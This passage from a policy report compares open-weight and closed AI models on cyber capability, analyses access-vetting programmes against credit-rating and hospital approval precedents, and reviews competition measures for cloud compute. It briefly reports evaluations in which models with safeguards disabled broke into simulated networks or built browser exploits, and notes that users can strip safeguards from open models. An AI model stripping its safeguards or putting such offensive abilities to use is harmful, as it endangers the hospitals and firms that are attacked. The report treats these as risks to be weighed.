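Raschka, an AI researcher, measures the lag using an index that puts models from different years on the same scale. For each major open-weight model, Raschka counts the days from when a publicly available closed model first scored as high to when the open model's weights were released. The Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 when its weights came out on 4 November, 64 days after Fable 5.1 had reached that score.

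The lag then grows by one day each day until someone releases a better open-weight model. By 3 December it had reached 93 days, and the best closed model was Fable 5.2, which scored 368.

Raschka measures the lag from a closed model's public release, so partners with early access have a longer lead. A partner that got a model 13 days early would be 77 days ahead of an open-weight model that came out 64 days after the public release.

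In cybersecurity the lag is longer. Barry estimates it at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, using a version of Epoch AI's index that combines results from hacking tests. In October the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160, between GPT-5.4 (released in March, 157) and GPT-5.5 (released in April, 162). The lag is the time from those two releases to the date of the estimate. The estimate is rough because some of the scores come from only a few tests.

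The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs its own hacking tests on models. In its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well on 70 short tasks as closed models released four months earlier. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it got about as far as a closed model almost seven months older. For open-weight models released in the first nine months of 2025, AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months.

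More recently, Kimi K3.1 Pro performed about as well as Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks, according to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June, and about five months later anyone with enough hardware could get similar abilities. AISI concluded that the gap had broadly held.

Open-weight models may look better on published tests than they are, because developers can train on similar questions. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong that compares 17 benchmarks, found a lag of eight to ten months on tests with private questions and four to six months on public ones. AISI writes many of its own tests, so its results deserve more weight here than scores on public benchmarks.

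A lag of about five months is too short for one model to entrench anyone, but the vetted group keeps getting new models. If the lag in hacking ability is 150 days and a new Mythos model appears every 75, vetted users stay about two models ahead of people who rely on open weights. The best closed models have kept improving. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models, with their safeguards switched off, broke into a well-defended simulated network in every completed run, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol, from June, had failed every time.

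Being two models behind matters less if the older model is good enough for the job. A business that wants help with routine code repairs may not notice the difference, but a security firm competing to find flaws everyone else has missed probably will.

Open weights also help competition more than security. An outsider that waits for an open-weight model gets it on the same day as attackers do, so it has no head start. In an Epoch AI test that Bogaart and colleagues describe, GLM-5.3 used Firefox patches that hadn't yet reached users to build working attacks on six versions of the browser, for about $1,000 each.

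### If open weights or chips become harder to get

Much of the outsiders' protection depends on Chinese companies. *Artificial Intelligence* reports that Chinese open-weight models accounted for about 66% of activity in July 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models.

If outsiders lost access to Chinese models, they would fall further behind. Raschka found that on 3 December the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the closed frontier, compared with 93 days for the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro. The American lag would have been longer before Amazon published Ergo's weights on 1 December.

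The US and Chinese governments have both considered restrictions. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) describes the No Adversarial AI Act, a bipartisan US proposal to bar federal agencies, with some exceptions, from using AI developed by foreign adversaries. Private companies could still use Chinese models under such a ban, though those that sell to the government might avoid them. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that the US government debated a ban on open weights over the summer and decided against it. China's draft export controls simplify licensing for open-source exports but could still let the Chinese government slow future releases.

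If publishing new models were banned, outsiders would keep the copies they already have but get no newer ones. Their lag would then grow by a month every month, and the vetted group's head start, which used to end after five months, would continue.

When a model is released can matter as much as how good it is. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that GLM-5.2 came out in June, while the US government was still keeping Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market. GLM-5.2 matched some public American models on long tasks, so customers who had lost Fable 5 had another option within about ten days. But it was a poor substitute for Mythos 5. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged it significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models.

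A shortage of chips would weaken the protection even without a ban. Just holding Kimi K3's 2.8 terabytes of weights takes 35 H100 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. At the H100's launch price, they would cost about $1.2 million. Most outsiders would rent chips or pay somebody else to run the model, and would then compete for capacity with the largest AI developers. Amazon, Google and Microsoft, all Glasswing launch partners, own much of the computing power those outsiders would need.

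Open models have not been consistently cheaper to run than closed ones so far. In AISI's tests, a long hacking run cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with the closed models it was compared with. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* found that Kimi K3, a more capable model, had no clear cost advantage over its closed rivals after accounting for its speed and the amount of text it produced. Open models do protect against a lasting advantage for now, but this depends on whether Chinese developers keep publishing them and outsiders can afford the hardware.

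### How to tell a head start from entrenchment

Anthropic's figures on flaws show that partners got a lot of use out of Mythos Preview. They don't show how much better the partners did than similar organisations without it, or whether they suffered fewer attacks. Besanson's paper is theoretical and doesn't measure what happened to partners.

Anthropic admitted partners in stages, so researchers could test this by comparing security companies that joined in April with similar ones that joined in June or October. Suppose two companies had equal sales in March, and by June the earlier partner's were 8% higher. If the gap shrank after the second company got the model, the first had only a head start. If the gap lasted for years, researchers would need to know whether the first company had a better product or was keeping its competitor out. They would also have to allow for the possibility that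 the first partners would have grown faster anyway, since Anthropic chose them partly for their importance.

Other signs would be easier to collect.

| What to observe | Suggests a head start | Suggests entrenchment |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusive windows compared with the time between models | L/T stays low or falls | L/T rises towards 100% |
| New approvals | Start-ups and small firms get in at similar rates to large ones | Places go mainly to existing partners |
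| Changes to the criteria | Outsiders can see and challenge them | New conditions match what existing partners already do |
| Customers' purchasing rules | Buyers compare products | Buyers insist on partner status |
| Abilities available to different firms | A spread that narrows after each release | Two separate groups that stay apart |
| Criticism from partners | Partners complain openly and keep their access | Partners complain only in anonymous surveys, or lose access after complaining |

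Besanson proposes looking for the two separate groups, which would distinguish withheld models from ordinary differences in service.

The clearest test is whether a restriction outlasts its original reason, and one such test may already be under way. Anthropic restricted Mythos 5 because its hacking abilities were dangerous in the wrong hands. That reason is weaker now that anyone with the hardware can download and run a model that matched it in AISI's tests. It still carries some weight, because the three simulated networks in those tests don't cover everything a hacker might do, and a hosted model is easier to use than one that needs dozens of chips. But if vetting for models of that strength continues long after open-weight alternatives are cheap and common, Anthropic and the government will need a different justification for it.

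## What happened in other industries where regulators approved a few firms?

AI companies began restricting their strongest models only this year, so nobody can yet observe the long-term effects. Two US approval systems in other industries have decades of history. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, gave three credit-rating agencies special status, and those three still issue most ratings. Many US states require hospitals to get permission before they add certain services. When Pennsylvania dropped that requirement, new heart surgery programmes opened within a few years.

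### Why the SEC's approval mattered

A credit rating is an opinion on how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. The SEC required stockbrokers to count their bonds at less than market value, to leave a safety margin. It began allowing a smaller deduction for bonds that a "nationally recognized statistical rating organization" (NRSRO) considered fairly safe. If the deduction fell from 15% to 5%, a broker with $100 million of bonds could count $95 million towards its required capital instead of $85 million.

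The SEC's staff decided that Standard & Poor's (S&P), Moody's and Fitch qualified as "nationally recognized statistical rating organizations", a term the SEC never defined. The Congressional Research Service (2024) described the SEC's approach as "we know it when we see it". Other agencies had to ask for a letter in which the staff promised not to recommend action against brokers that relied on their ratings. According to the SEC's *Report on the Role and Function of Credit Rating Agencies* (2003), the staff gradually settled on general criteria, such as finances, staffing and independence. But applicants complained that they couldn't tell how much evidence they needed or how long a decision would take.

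The SEC had created the status for a single rule, but it soon spread to other rules. Money market funds had to buy securities with high grades from recognised agencies, or unrated ones of similar quality. Congress used the status in laws on mortgage securities and banking, several states used it in their insurance codes, and investors wrote it into private contracts. A company selling bonds therefore had little reason to pay even a good agency if it was unrecognised, because many buyers couldn't use its rating to meet these requirements.

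The most important criterion required a rating agency to show that the main users of ratings across the country already considered it credible. This made entry even harder for newcomers, because those users had good reasons to prefer agencies that regulators had already approved. In 1998 the Justice Department warned that the requirement would probably create a "nearly insurmountable barrier to new entry".

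### Who got in before 2006

SEC staff did recognise four more agencies between 1982 and 1991, after each had been issuing ratings for 8 to 17 years. All four later merged with or sold themselves to other recognised agencies, so only the original three were left by January 2003. Two more had joined them by September 2006.

Other agencies waited much longer for SEC approval. Rating and Investment Information, a leading Japanese agency, tried for a decade. One of its executives told senators that the process had been "an exercise in delay and disappointment", according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Credit Rating Agency Reform Act of 2006*. SEC staff turned down LACE Financial, a small American agency, in 2000. Its president, Barron Putnam, said LACE "just stopped growing" after a competitor got approval.

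Putnam had an obvious interest in blaming the SEC. The recognised agencies said the status made little difference to their business, but they had an interest in saying so too. Sean Egan's testimony is harder to dismiss because his agency, Egan-Jones, also lacked the status, yet he told the SEC that an unrecognised agency could still build a sustainable business.

The SEC needed some standard, because a regulator can't safely rely on ratings from anyone who issues them. But its approval didn't guarantee accurate ratings. The recognised agencies rated the energy company Enron a good credit risk until four days before it declared bankruptcy in 2001.

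### How Congress opened registration

The SEC asked for public comments on the system in 1994 and proposed formal criteria in 1997, but never adopted them. In 2006, Congress passed the *Credit Rating Agency Reform Act*, which replaced the staff letters with a registration process that had published conditions.

To register with the SEC, a rating agency needed three years in business and written statements from at least ten large investors that had used its ratings for three years. The SEC had 90 days to register the agency or begin proceedings to refuse it, in which it had to give its grounds and offer a hearing. A newcomer still had to win customers before it could register, but it needed ten of them rather than a national reputation. Agencies that already had staff letters didn't have to provide the ten statements, so the reform left them a small advantage.

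The reform soon doubled the number of registered agencies, to ten by June 2008. *NRSRO Orders and Notices* shows that the SEC registered seven agencies on one day in September 2007, including the Japanese agency that had waited a decade. Egan-Jones followed in December and LACE in February 2008.

The SEC can still reject applicants. In March 2026 it publicly questioned whether Egan-Jones had the resources to rate two more kinds of debt, and promised a hearing and a decision by 12 August, according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC Questions Egan-Jones Over Bid to Again Rate Government Debt* (2026). Egan-Jones (2026) announced that the SEC had turned it down on that date, but the firm had at least known beforehand what the SEC doubted and when it would decide.

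### Did the three largest agencies lose their lead?

Agencies didn't report how many ratings they had outstanding until 2007, so the figures before the reform cover only revenue. The later figures come mainly from the SEC (2025) and, for 2012, from Carrier Management (2013), an insurance trade publication.

| Date | Approved agencies | Three largest agencies' share of ratings | Their share of revenue |
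|---|---|---|---|
| Shortly before the 2006 Act | 5 | Not reported | About 95% |
| End of 2007 | 8 | 98.8% | – |
| End of 2012 | 10 | 96.5% | 94.7% |
| End of 2023 | 10 | 94.15% | 91.9% |

The number of approved agencies doubled within two years of the Act, but the share of ratings held by S&P, Moody's and Fitch fell by less than five percentage points in 16 years. At that pace, the share would take nearly another 50 years to fall to 80%. An eleventh agency registered in January 2026.

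The three largest agencies face more competition in some markets than their share of all ratings suggests. Government bonds make up 77% of all outstanding ratings, and the three agencies have almost all of those. Excluding government bonds, their share is about 79%. It is 67% for asset-backed securities, which investors buy to receive the payments on a pool of loans.

LACE became one of the more successful challengers after changing its name to Kroll Bond Rating Agency. In 2023 Kroll and Fitch each rated every US deal in one large category of commercial mortgage securities, where deals usually have ratings from several agencies. Kroll and another smaller agency, DBRS, have also done well in newer products, such as securities backed by online consumer loans, where investors may have been less used to relying on particular agencies.

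So approving more rating agencies late did let in useful competitors, but it didn't remove the advantages that the first three had built up over the previous three decades. Some of those advantages were beyond Congress's control. Many pension funds and other investors have guidelines that name S&P, Moody's and Fitch. Some bond indices, the lists of bonds that many funds track, include only bonds rated by particular agencies. In 2010 Congress told regulators to stop relying on ratings, but private investors could keep their guidelines.

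The SEC's approval can't explain the whole of the lead. The three agencies were already the main ones before 1975. They have long reputations, and a large agency can spread its costs over more ratings. A borrower may also want only two or three ratings, which leaves little work for a fourth agency. Britain has its own registration system, and its ratings market is highly concentrated too, with a score of 2,843 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index in 2024, according to the FCA's *Credit Rating Agency UK market share report for 2024*. (The FCA is Britain's financial regulator.)

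Regulation after the reform also had drawbacks. Small agencies objected that new rules following the 2008 financial crisis would burden them, and the SEC accepted that the rules might discourage entry. It is impossible to say how much of the 94% the staff letters account for, because we can't know how the past 50 years would have gone without them.

### Hospitals that need permission to expand

Certificate-of-need laws make a hospital prove that its area needs a new service, such as heart surgery, before offering it. Lawmakers worried that hospitals would otherwise build too much and pass the cost on to patients and insurers. A 1974 federal law pushed nearly every state to adopt such a system. Congress repealed that law in 1986, and some states then dropped their own laws.

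The details vary by state, but a hospital typically applies to a state agency and submits figures on the local population and the services already available. Existing hospitals can object, and in many states they can demand a hearing or appeal against an approval. If a hospital wants to start heart surgery in a city where a competitor already offers it, the competitor can argue that it has unused operating rooms. That may be true and relevant, but the competitor also stands to lose patients. Even if it loses, it may delay the new service by months or years.

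Pennsylvania's law expired at the end of 1996. *Input Constraints and the Efficiency of Entry* (David Cutler, Robert Huckman and Jonathan Kolstad, 2010) studied heart bypass surgery in the state before and after the change, and found that the number of hospitals offering the operation grew by roughly half.

Good surgeons were scarce, and the new programmes competed for them. Cutler and colleagues found that patients shifted towards surgeons with lower death rates, adjusted for how ill their patients had been. They concluded that this benefit roughly equalled the cost of setting up the new programmes. The study therefore gives little support to the fear that open entry would harm patients by giving each surgical team less practice, but it doesn't show a large gain from repeal either.

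In an earlier study, published in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2002, Mary Vaughan-Sarrazin and colleagues found lower death rates among older bypass patients in states with these laws. They compared more than 900,000 patients across the US. About 5.1% died in states without the laws, compared with 4.4% in states that had them throughout the period. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for differences between patients. Hospitals in states with the laws also did far more bypass operations each, which fits the argument about practice.

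However, states with and without the laws may differ in other ways that affect survival. *Certificate of Need (CON) for Cardiac Care* (2009), by Vivian Ho, Meei-Hsiang Ku-Goto and James Jollis, found that deaths after bypass surgery fell in states that dropped their laws compared with states that kept them, although the difference didn't last.

The case that these laws save lives looks weak, because studies that follow states before and after a change in the law are better evidence than a comparison between states. Pennsylvania may be a favourable example, though, because the state published death rates for each heart surgeon's patients, which could have helped the better surgeons attract more of them.

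### Which features kept newcomers out?

Four features of these systems could make approval protect the firms already inside. Vetting for AI models has some of them.

| Feature | Credit ratings before 2006 | Certificates of need | Restricted AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague criteria | "National recognition" | Local "need" | Detailed for Anthropic's tiers; unpublished for the government's undefined "trusted partners" |
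| Existing firms may object | No formal right | Often a formal right | No known formal right |
| No firm deadline | Some applicants waited a decade | Appeals can prolong a case | Anthropic has targets for its two lower tiers; the government has published none |
| Other rules require approval | Many laws and private contracts | The law itself bans unapproved services | No general requirement known |

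When criteria are vague, applicants struggle to meet them and officials can easily apply them unevenly. The damage is greater when there is no deadline, because an official can leave an application undecided instead of issuing a refusal that might need defending. The 2006 Act dealt with both problems, and the SEC registered the first new agencies within a year.

A right to object is more complicated, because existing firms often know things that officials don't. A security company might know that an applicant has a history of careless work. But it could report this as evidence without having the power to delay the decision.

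Approval requirements set by outside parties seem the hardest to undo. Once investors had written the three agencies' names into their guidelines, changing the law couldn't remove them. Something similar could happen in AI if insurers or bank regulators began to require the use of security firms with access to restricted models. Customers might then still prefer the original partners even if the gatekeeper opened its programme to everyone.

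### How far does the comparison carry over to AI?

The hospital and ratings industries can only suggest what might happen in AI, because the differences are large. The states decided which hospitals could offer a service, and the SEC decided whose ratings counted under its rules, whereas AI companies and officials mostly decide who can use a tool. A firm without Mythos can still sell security services, and no known general rule steers customers towards firms that have it. Exclusion should therefore harm competition less than in those industries, unless customers come to see the tool as essential.

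Mistakes in AI vetting could also hurt more people outside the programme. Bad credit ratings hurt outsiders too, and the official inquiry into the 2008 financial crisis blamed rating agencies for giving top grades to risky mortgage bonds. But registering another rating agency doesn't give it a way to attack anyone, whereas a dishonest or careless user of a hacking model could help someone break into a hospital's computers. That risk justifies stricter checks than a rating agency or a heart surgery unit would need, and sometimes a deliberate delay.

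AI models also become outdated within months. The original rating agencies had decades to build reputations around their status, but an open-weight model matched Mythos 5 in AISI's tests after about five months, so a brief exclusion may do little lasting damage. Slow decisions, however, do more harm when models are replaced this quickly. New Mythos models have been coming out less than 90 days apart, so an applicant that waited the 90 days the 2006 Act allows for a decision could miss an entire model.

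Access to AI is also much easier to widen. A hospital needs operating rooms, equipment and surgeons before it can treat its first heart patient. An AI company can admit another user once it has checked the applicant and has enough computing power to serve them. It can also withdraw access the same day, although this won't undo harm the user has already caused.

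## Which measures would give more people access to compute?

Governments can stop large companies from buying rivals or binding them through contracts, make it easier to switch cloud providers, require those providers to treat customers equally, build public data centres, or encourage open-weight models. Only public data centres add computing power directly. The other measures mostly change who can use existing chips, and on what terms.

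### Competition law

A large market share is usually lawful. US law punishes a monopolist only if it won or kept its position by excluding rivals, and EU law bans the abuse of a dominant position but not the position itself. If a large share were illegal, a company that kept winning customers with a better chip would eventually have to stop. Nvidia's share of chip design, over 60%, is therefore not an offence in itself.

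Regulators have more power over mergers, because they can stop a deal before it closes. Nvidia offered $40 billion for Arm, whose processor designs many of Nvidia's rivals use. The FTC sued to block the deal in December 2021, and Nvidia abandoned it two months later.

The result of a merger review can depend on how the regulator defines the market. Suppose two hyperscalers, each with 12% of the world's AI compute, wanted to merge. The merger would add 288 points (2 × 12 × 12) to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, taking it from about 1,230 to about 1,520, still below the US threshold for a highly concentrated market. But if the regulator counted only the four hyperscalers with cloud businesses, each of the two would have about a quarter of the market. The merger would then add about 1,200 points to an index already at 2,500, and US regulators would presume the merger was harmful.

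AI developers and cloud companies have mostly formed partnerships instead of merging. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority spent 15 months deciding whether it could review Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI as a merger. It concluded in March 2025 that it couldn't, because Microsoft hadn't gained enough control over OpenAI.

Exclusive contracts are also lawful unless they shut competitors out of a large part of the market, and proving that takes years. The US Justice Department sued Google in October 2020 over deals that made it the default search engine on phones and browsers. A judge ruled against Google in August 2024 and in September 2025 set remedies that also banned exclusive deals for Google's Gemini app. So competition law can restrict exclusive deals in AI, but it works slowly. If the computing power added each quarter kept doubling every nine months, it would grow about ninetyfold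 in the nearly five years between the lawsuit and the remedies.

Competition law can release some of the chips tied up in exclusive deals, but it doesn't add new ones. Its main drawback, apart from delay, is that blocking a partnership between a developer and a cloud company may also block the cloud company's investment, and the developer may then have to buy less compute.

### The UK's cloud inquiry

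Regulators use cloud rules to try to fix the market without proving that anyone broke the law. In July 2025, after a 22-month inquiry, the CMA concluded that competition in cloud services was not working well (*Cloud services market investigation*, 2025).

Amazon and Microsoft each receive up to 40% of what British customers spend on cloud services. The CMA found that technical differences and "egress" fees for moving data out make it hard for customers to leave a cloud or use two at once. It also found that Microsoft charges Amazon and Google much more for some of its business software than it charges customers of its own cloud, Azure. A company that relies on that software therefore pays more to run it on a rival's cloud.

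The inquiry recommended that the CMA's board consider giving both companies "strategic market status", which would let the regulator impose binding rules on their clouds. In March 2026 the board chose not to prioritise the investigations this would require, as the law firm Macfarlanes noted, and accepted voluntary changes instead. According to the CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026), both companies agreed to drop egress fees for at least 180 days when a British customer switches, reduce them for customers who use several clouds, and connect their data centres directly to each other's and to Google's.

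These are real improvements, but the companies can interpret some of their promises in their own favor. The Stack pointed out that Amazon can decide for itself whether to cooperate further on technical compatibility. The CMA saw no material progress on Microsoft's software prices, so in May it opened an investigation into Microsoft's business software. In October it proposed giving Microsoft strategic market status, and it must decide by 13 February 2027, according to its *Proposed decision* (2026). That deadline is 40 months after the cloud inquiry began, and the CMA would still have to write the rules.

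Lower egress fees would help ordinary businesses more than AI developers. At five cents a gigabyte, a start-up would pay $25,000 to move 500 terabytes of training data to another cloud. Renting 1,000 H100s for a month at $2.50 an hour each would cost $1.8 million. The start-up's bigger problem is finding a cloud with 1,000 chips to spare.

### The EU's cloud investigations

The EU went further on 8 December 2026, when it designated Amazon Web Services and Azure under the Digital Markets Act (DMA), a law that imposes duties on very large digital services. They are the first cloud services the law covers, and they have six months to comply, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act*. Breaking the rules can cost a company up to 10% of its worldwide annual turnover.

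The law normally covers services with at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users in the EU. Clouds had fallen outside it because they sell mainly to companies, and it is hard to count the people who use a service through a corporate contract. The Commission therefore had to investigate whether the two clouds were important gateways anyway. In June it took the preliminary position that they were, partly because their AI tools and partnerships had become "a decisive factor in cloud procurement", according to the European Commission's *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (2026).

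In *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight*, Kirkwood (2026) identifies two duties in the EU's Digital Markets Act that clearly apply to cloud providers. A provider must let customers switch between the software services it offers, so it might have to unbundle its own. It must also let customers move their data out continuously and in real time. Few of the law's other duties suit cloud providers. The law requires fair and nondiscriminatory terms of access only from app stores, search engines and social networks.

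The Commission can extend that duty to cloud services, and it is still investigating, in a third inquiry, whether the law's current duties suit them. IBTimes UK's *EU Launches DMA Investigation into US Hyperscalers over Market Power* reported that the findings were due within 18 months of November 2025, so they should arrive by about May 2027. Until then, a start-up in Berlin will find it easier to leave Azure but will have no greater right to use Azure's chips.

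Foo (2026), in *Amazon and Microsoft ordered to comply with EU’s Big Tech gatekeeper rules*, reports that Amazon plans to challenge its designation in court and that Microsoft complains the Commission ignored Google's growing cloud business. Microsoft has an interest in seeing a competitor regulated too, but its complaint is reasonable for AI, because Google owns about a quarter of the world's AI compute, more than either Amazon or Microsoft.

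### Equal treatment and separation

Neither inquiry has required a cloud company to serve its competitors on equal terms. In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, the legal scholars Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) propose such a requirement and a stricter alternative, borrowing from the laws that governed railways, telephones and electricity.

A nondiscrimination rule lets a company run two connected businesses if it treats outside customers as well as it treats its own business. Structural separation bans it from running both. In 1906, for example, Congress barred railways from carrying most goods made by companies they had a stake in, so that no railway would have a reason to favour its own coal over somebody else's.

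| Layer | What Narechania and Sitaraman suggest |
|---|---|
| Chips | Designers and manufacturers serve customers equally while chips are scarce; subsidies go to newer firms as well as the leaders |
| Clouds | Separation from models and applications, or else open access at uniform, published prices; easier movement between clouds; a public cloud |
| Data | Equal access to commercial data collections; shared training that leaves each company's data where it is; more public datasets |
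| Models | Equal access for companies that build on them; a common interface, so that customers can change models easily |
| Applications | Mostly benefit from the rules for the other layers |

They place the most emphasis on barring cloud providers from owning model or application businesses. A regulator can easily see whether a provider owns such a business, but to check that it treats customers equally, the regulator must inspect prices, queues and service, and may also have to rely on complaints from customers who are afraid of their supplier.

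No US law imposes either rule on cloud providers or AI developers. Neither rule would increase the number of chips, but together they could affect most of the compute that frontier developers rent.

### When a cloud competes with its customer

For example, a cloud company might have 100,000 new chips when its own AI lab and an outside developer with competing models each want 80,000. With no rule, the company could give its lab all 80,000 and rent the other 20,000 to the competitor. Under a nondiscrimination rule, each would get 50,000.

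The company could still hurt its competitor by raising the price for everyone. At $3 an hour each, 50,000 chips cost about $1.3 billion a year. If the price doubled, the outside developer would have to find another $1.3 billion a year. The company's own lab would pay the same increase, but to its parent, so the group would lose nothing. Equal prices therefore protect the developer only if a regulator also caps them. Narechania and Sitaraman mention such rate regulation as a possible addition.

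If a cloud company had to sell its AI lab, it would no longer have a motive to favor that lab over a rival developer, because both would be ordinary customers. But the company might still favor the customer with the bigger order, so Narechania and Sitaraman think a separated cloud company may also need a nondiscrimination rule.

Equal treatment is also hard to define during a shortage. Suppose the 100,000 chips attract one order for 160,000 and forty for 1,000 each. If everyone gets half of what they asked for, the large customer gets 80,000 chips and each small one gets 500, which may be too few for its project. Customers would soon learn to ask for twice what they need. If the cloud fills the small orders first, the large customer gets 60,000. Both methods treat customers equally in some sense, so a regulator would have to choose between them.

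Cloud companies don't always favour themselves. Google's million-chip deal with Anthropic left Google's own AI lab short of chips, according to SemiAnalysis. A strict rule requiring uniform terms might have blocked that deal. If Congress copied the railway law closely, Amazon and Google might also have to choose between hosting Anthropic and owning part of it.

### Would cloud companies still invest?

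The main objection to these rules is that companies would build fewer data centres. Suppose a company expects a data centre to return 12% a year, including four percentage points from the help it gives the company's own AI products. If borrowing costs 9%, the project is worthwhile. If a rule removes those four points, the return falls to 8% and the company doesn't build, so small developers would have equal access to fewer chips.

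Combining the layers can also bring technical benefits. Narechania and Sitaraman accept that a company might design better chips if it also runs the clouds and models that use them. They are unsure whether integration or competition is better overall, and warn that companies may use technical arguments to protect their profits.

According to research described in *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition* (Corrigan, 2025), more competition at first makes companies innovate more, but too much leaves them with little money to invest and makes it easier for rivals to copy them. Corrigan thinks AI is at greater risk of too little competition, and gives the example of AT&T, whose US telephone monopoly funded the Bell Labs research that led to the semiconductor. In 1956, a settlement with the government forced AT&T to license more than 7,800 patents for free. Follow-on innovation outside telecommunications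 rose by 15%, much of it from small and medium-sized companies.

The 1956 AT&T settlement is encouraging but only partly relevant to compute. Unlike a patent, which thousands of companies can use at once, a chip is unavailable to others while one developer is using it. The settlement also shared inventions that AT&T had already paid for, whereas a rule for cloud providers would affect data centres not yet built.

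As long as demand for chips exceeds supply, a modest nondiscrimination rule probably wouldn't stop much construction. CoreWeave's growth suggests that a cloud provider can raise money without its own frontier models, although Nvidia's promise to buy CoreWeave's unsold capacity helped. Full separation is riskier because it would also cut off some of the investment that leading developers now get from their suppliers.

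### Public compute

A government can avoid these arguments by buying chips itself. A public data centre can serve universities and start-ups that no cloud company considers worth a discount, and it gives private clouds some price competition.

| Programme | Money | Chips | Users | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), US | $2.6 billion over six years, as proposed in 2023 | A mixture from public agencies and companies | Researchers and teachers, by application | Pilot since January 2024 |
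| AI gigafactories, EU | €30 billion, if private investors provide €20 billion | About 100,000 per site in the original plan | Public bodies and private users in participating countries | Bidding opened in July 2026 |
| Isambard-AI, UK | £225 million | 5,448 from Nvidia | Mainly researchers, by application | Running since July 2025 |

Isambard-AI, in Bristol, is the easiest to compare with a private site because each of its chips is about as fast as an H100. Cottier and Bye's figures imply that SpaceX's Colossus 2 has nearly 1.2 million H100-equivalents, so Isambard-AI has about 0.5% as much computing power.

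Isambard-AI has plenty of computing power for research but not for training frontier models. If its chips ran at 40% of their theoretical speed, a training run of 10^26 calculations would occupy the whole machine for about 18 months. One of its application routes gives a project up to 10,000 chip-hours, worth about $25,000 at $2.50 an hour, and the machine could support more than 4,000 projects of that size a year. The UK government plans to increase its public AI computing power twentyfold by 2030, but a machine twenty times as large as Isambard-AI would still have less than a tenth of Colossus 2's current computing power.

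NAIRR's proposed budget of about $430 million a year is also small compared with the leading developers' spending. Anthropic spent that much on compute and related infrastructure every four days in the third quarter of 2026. A bill to give NAIRR a permanent legal basis lapsed at the end of the 2023–24 Congress.

The EU's gigafactories are more ambitious. With 100,000 of Nvidia's B200 or B300 chips, a site would have just over a fifth of Colossus 2's computing power. But Andrei Stan (2026) reports in *7 „gigafabrici” de AI de ultimă generație* that the Commission wants the sites running by mid-2028. If the largest private site doubled in capacity every nine months until then, a gigafactory with those chips would have only about 5% of its computing power. Installing newer chips could raise that share.

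Europe also has to raise the money for its AI gigafactories. The EU and its member states hope to provide more than €10 billion and attract another €20 billion from private investors, according to Telecompaper's *EU opens tender for EUR 10 bln in funding for AI gigafactories*. *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories'* (Alina Maria Stan, 2026) reports that they had committed only about €1 billion when bidding opened. Even the full €30 billion, for up to seven sites, is roughly what OpenAI's single site at Abilene will cost.

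### Does public money go to the same suppliers?

Much public compute still depends on large American companies. Isambard-AI runs on Nvidia chips, and the EU's AI gigafactories will also depend on American chips. The NAIRR pilot relies partly on contributions from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Nvidia. Narechania and Sitaraman want NAIRR to be a true public option, because paying the large cloud companies to serve researchers could entrench those companies further.

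A public programme that buys chips from Nvidia, instead of renting them from a cloud company, decides who uses them for as long as they work, and can reserve time for researchers with no money. It still depends on Nvidia for the next generation of chips, and on the US government if it needs an export licence. Public programmes therefore do little about concentration in chip design and manufacturing, but they can reduce a cloud company's power over its smallest customers.

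If private investors put up two-thirds of the money for the gigafactories, they will probably expect to sell much of the computing power at market prices. Small developers would benefit only if the contracts reserved some of that computing power for them. Narechania and Sitaraman suggest another form of ownership, a research cloud that universities, nonprofits and government would own together. Its users would set the allocation rules, though they would still have to pay for the chips.

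### Open-weight models as a substitute

Most organisations want to use a good model and have no interest in training one. An open-weight model saves them the cost of training, and no developer can cut off their access to it. If Windsurf had built its product on open weights, Anthropic's refusal to supply Claude would have mattered much less.

Someone still has to run the model, and Kimi K3 needs 35 H100s just to hold its weights. Servers usually contain eight chips each, so a user would rent 40, which costs about $880,000 a year at $2.50 an hour. That is far too much for a small hospital, but a hosting company can spread the cost over many customers. If several hosts offer the same model, a customer turned away by one can go to another. Together, the hosts need enough chips to meet demand, and many hosts rent theirs from the hyperscalers.

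Narechania and Sitaraman consider open models an incomplete answer because a large cloud company can favour its own model or copy what open developers have made. Their example of copying is Amazon's DocumentDB, a database service based on the open-source MongoDB. Openness can also strengthen a company that already dominates. Meta gave away PyTorch, software for building AI models, and can now easily adopt the work of researchers who use it. Some licences forbid people from using an open model to challenge its owner.

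Publishing model weights is mostly legal in late 2026, and the US government's framework for reviewing new models excludes open models. These models are months behind the frontier in capability, a much smaller gap than the one in size between public data centres and frontier ones. Their main drawback is the risk of misuse, because the developer can't cut off someone who uses a downloaded copy to attack a hospital, and a skilled user can remove the safeguards.

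The objection has become stronger as open models have improved, since Kimi K3.1 Pro performed about as well as Mythos 5 in AISI's tests. It is much weaker for models that can't do serious harm, which still meet most business needs. Developers could publish those models immediately and hold back a model with dangerous abilities until defenders have had time to prepare. That delay would preserve some of the vetted group's lead.

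### What each measure leaves untouched

| Measure | What it addresses | What it leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|
| Merger and partnership review | A large company absorbing a rival or supplier | Growth from reinvested revenue |
| Limits on exclusive deals | Contracts that tie up chips or developers | Shortages, and discounts for large customers |
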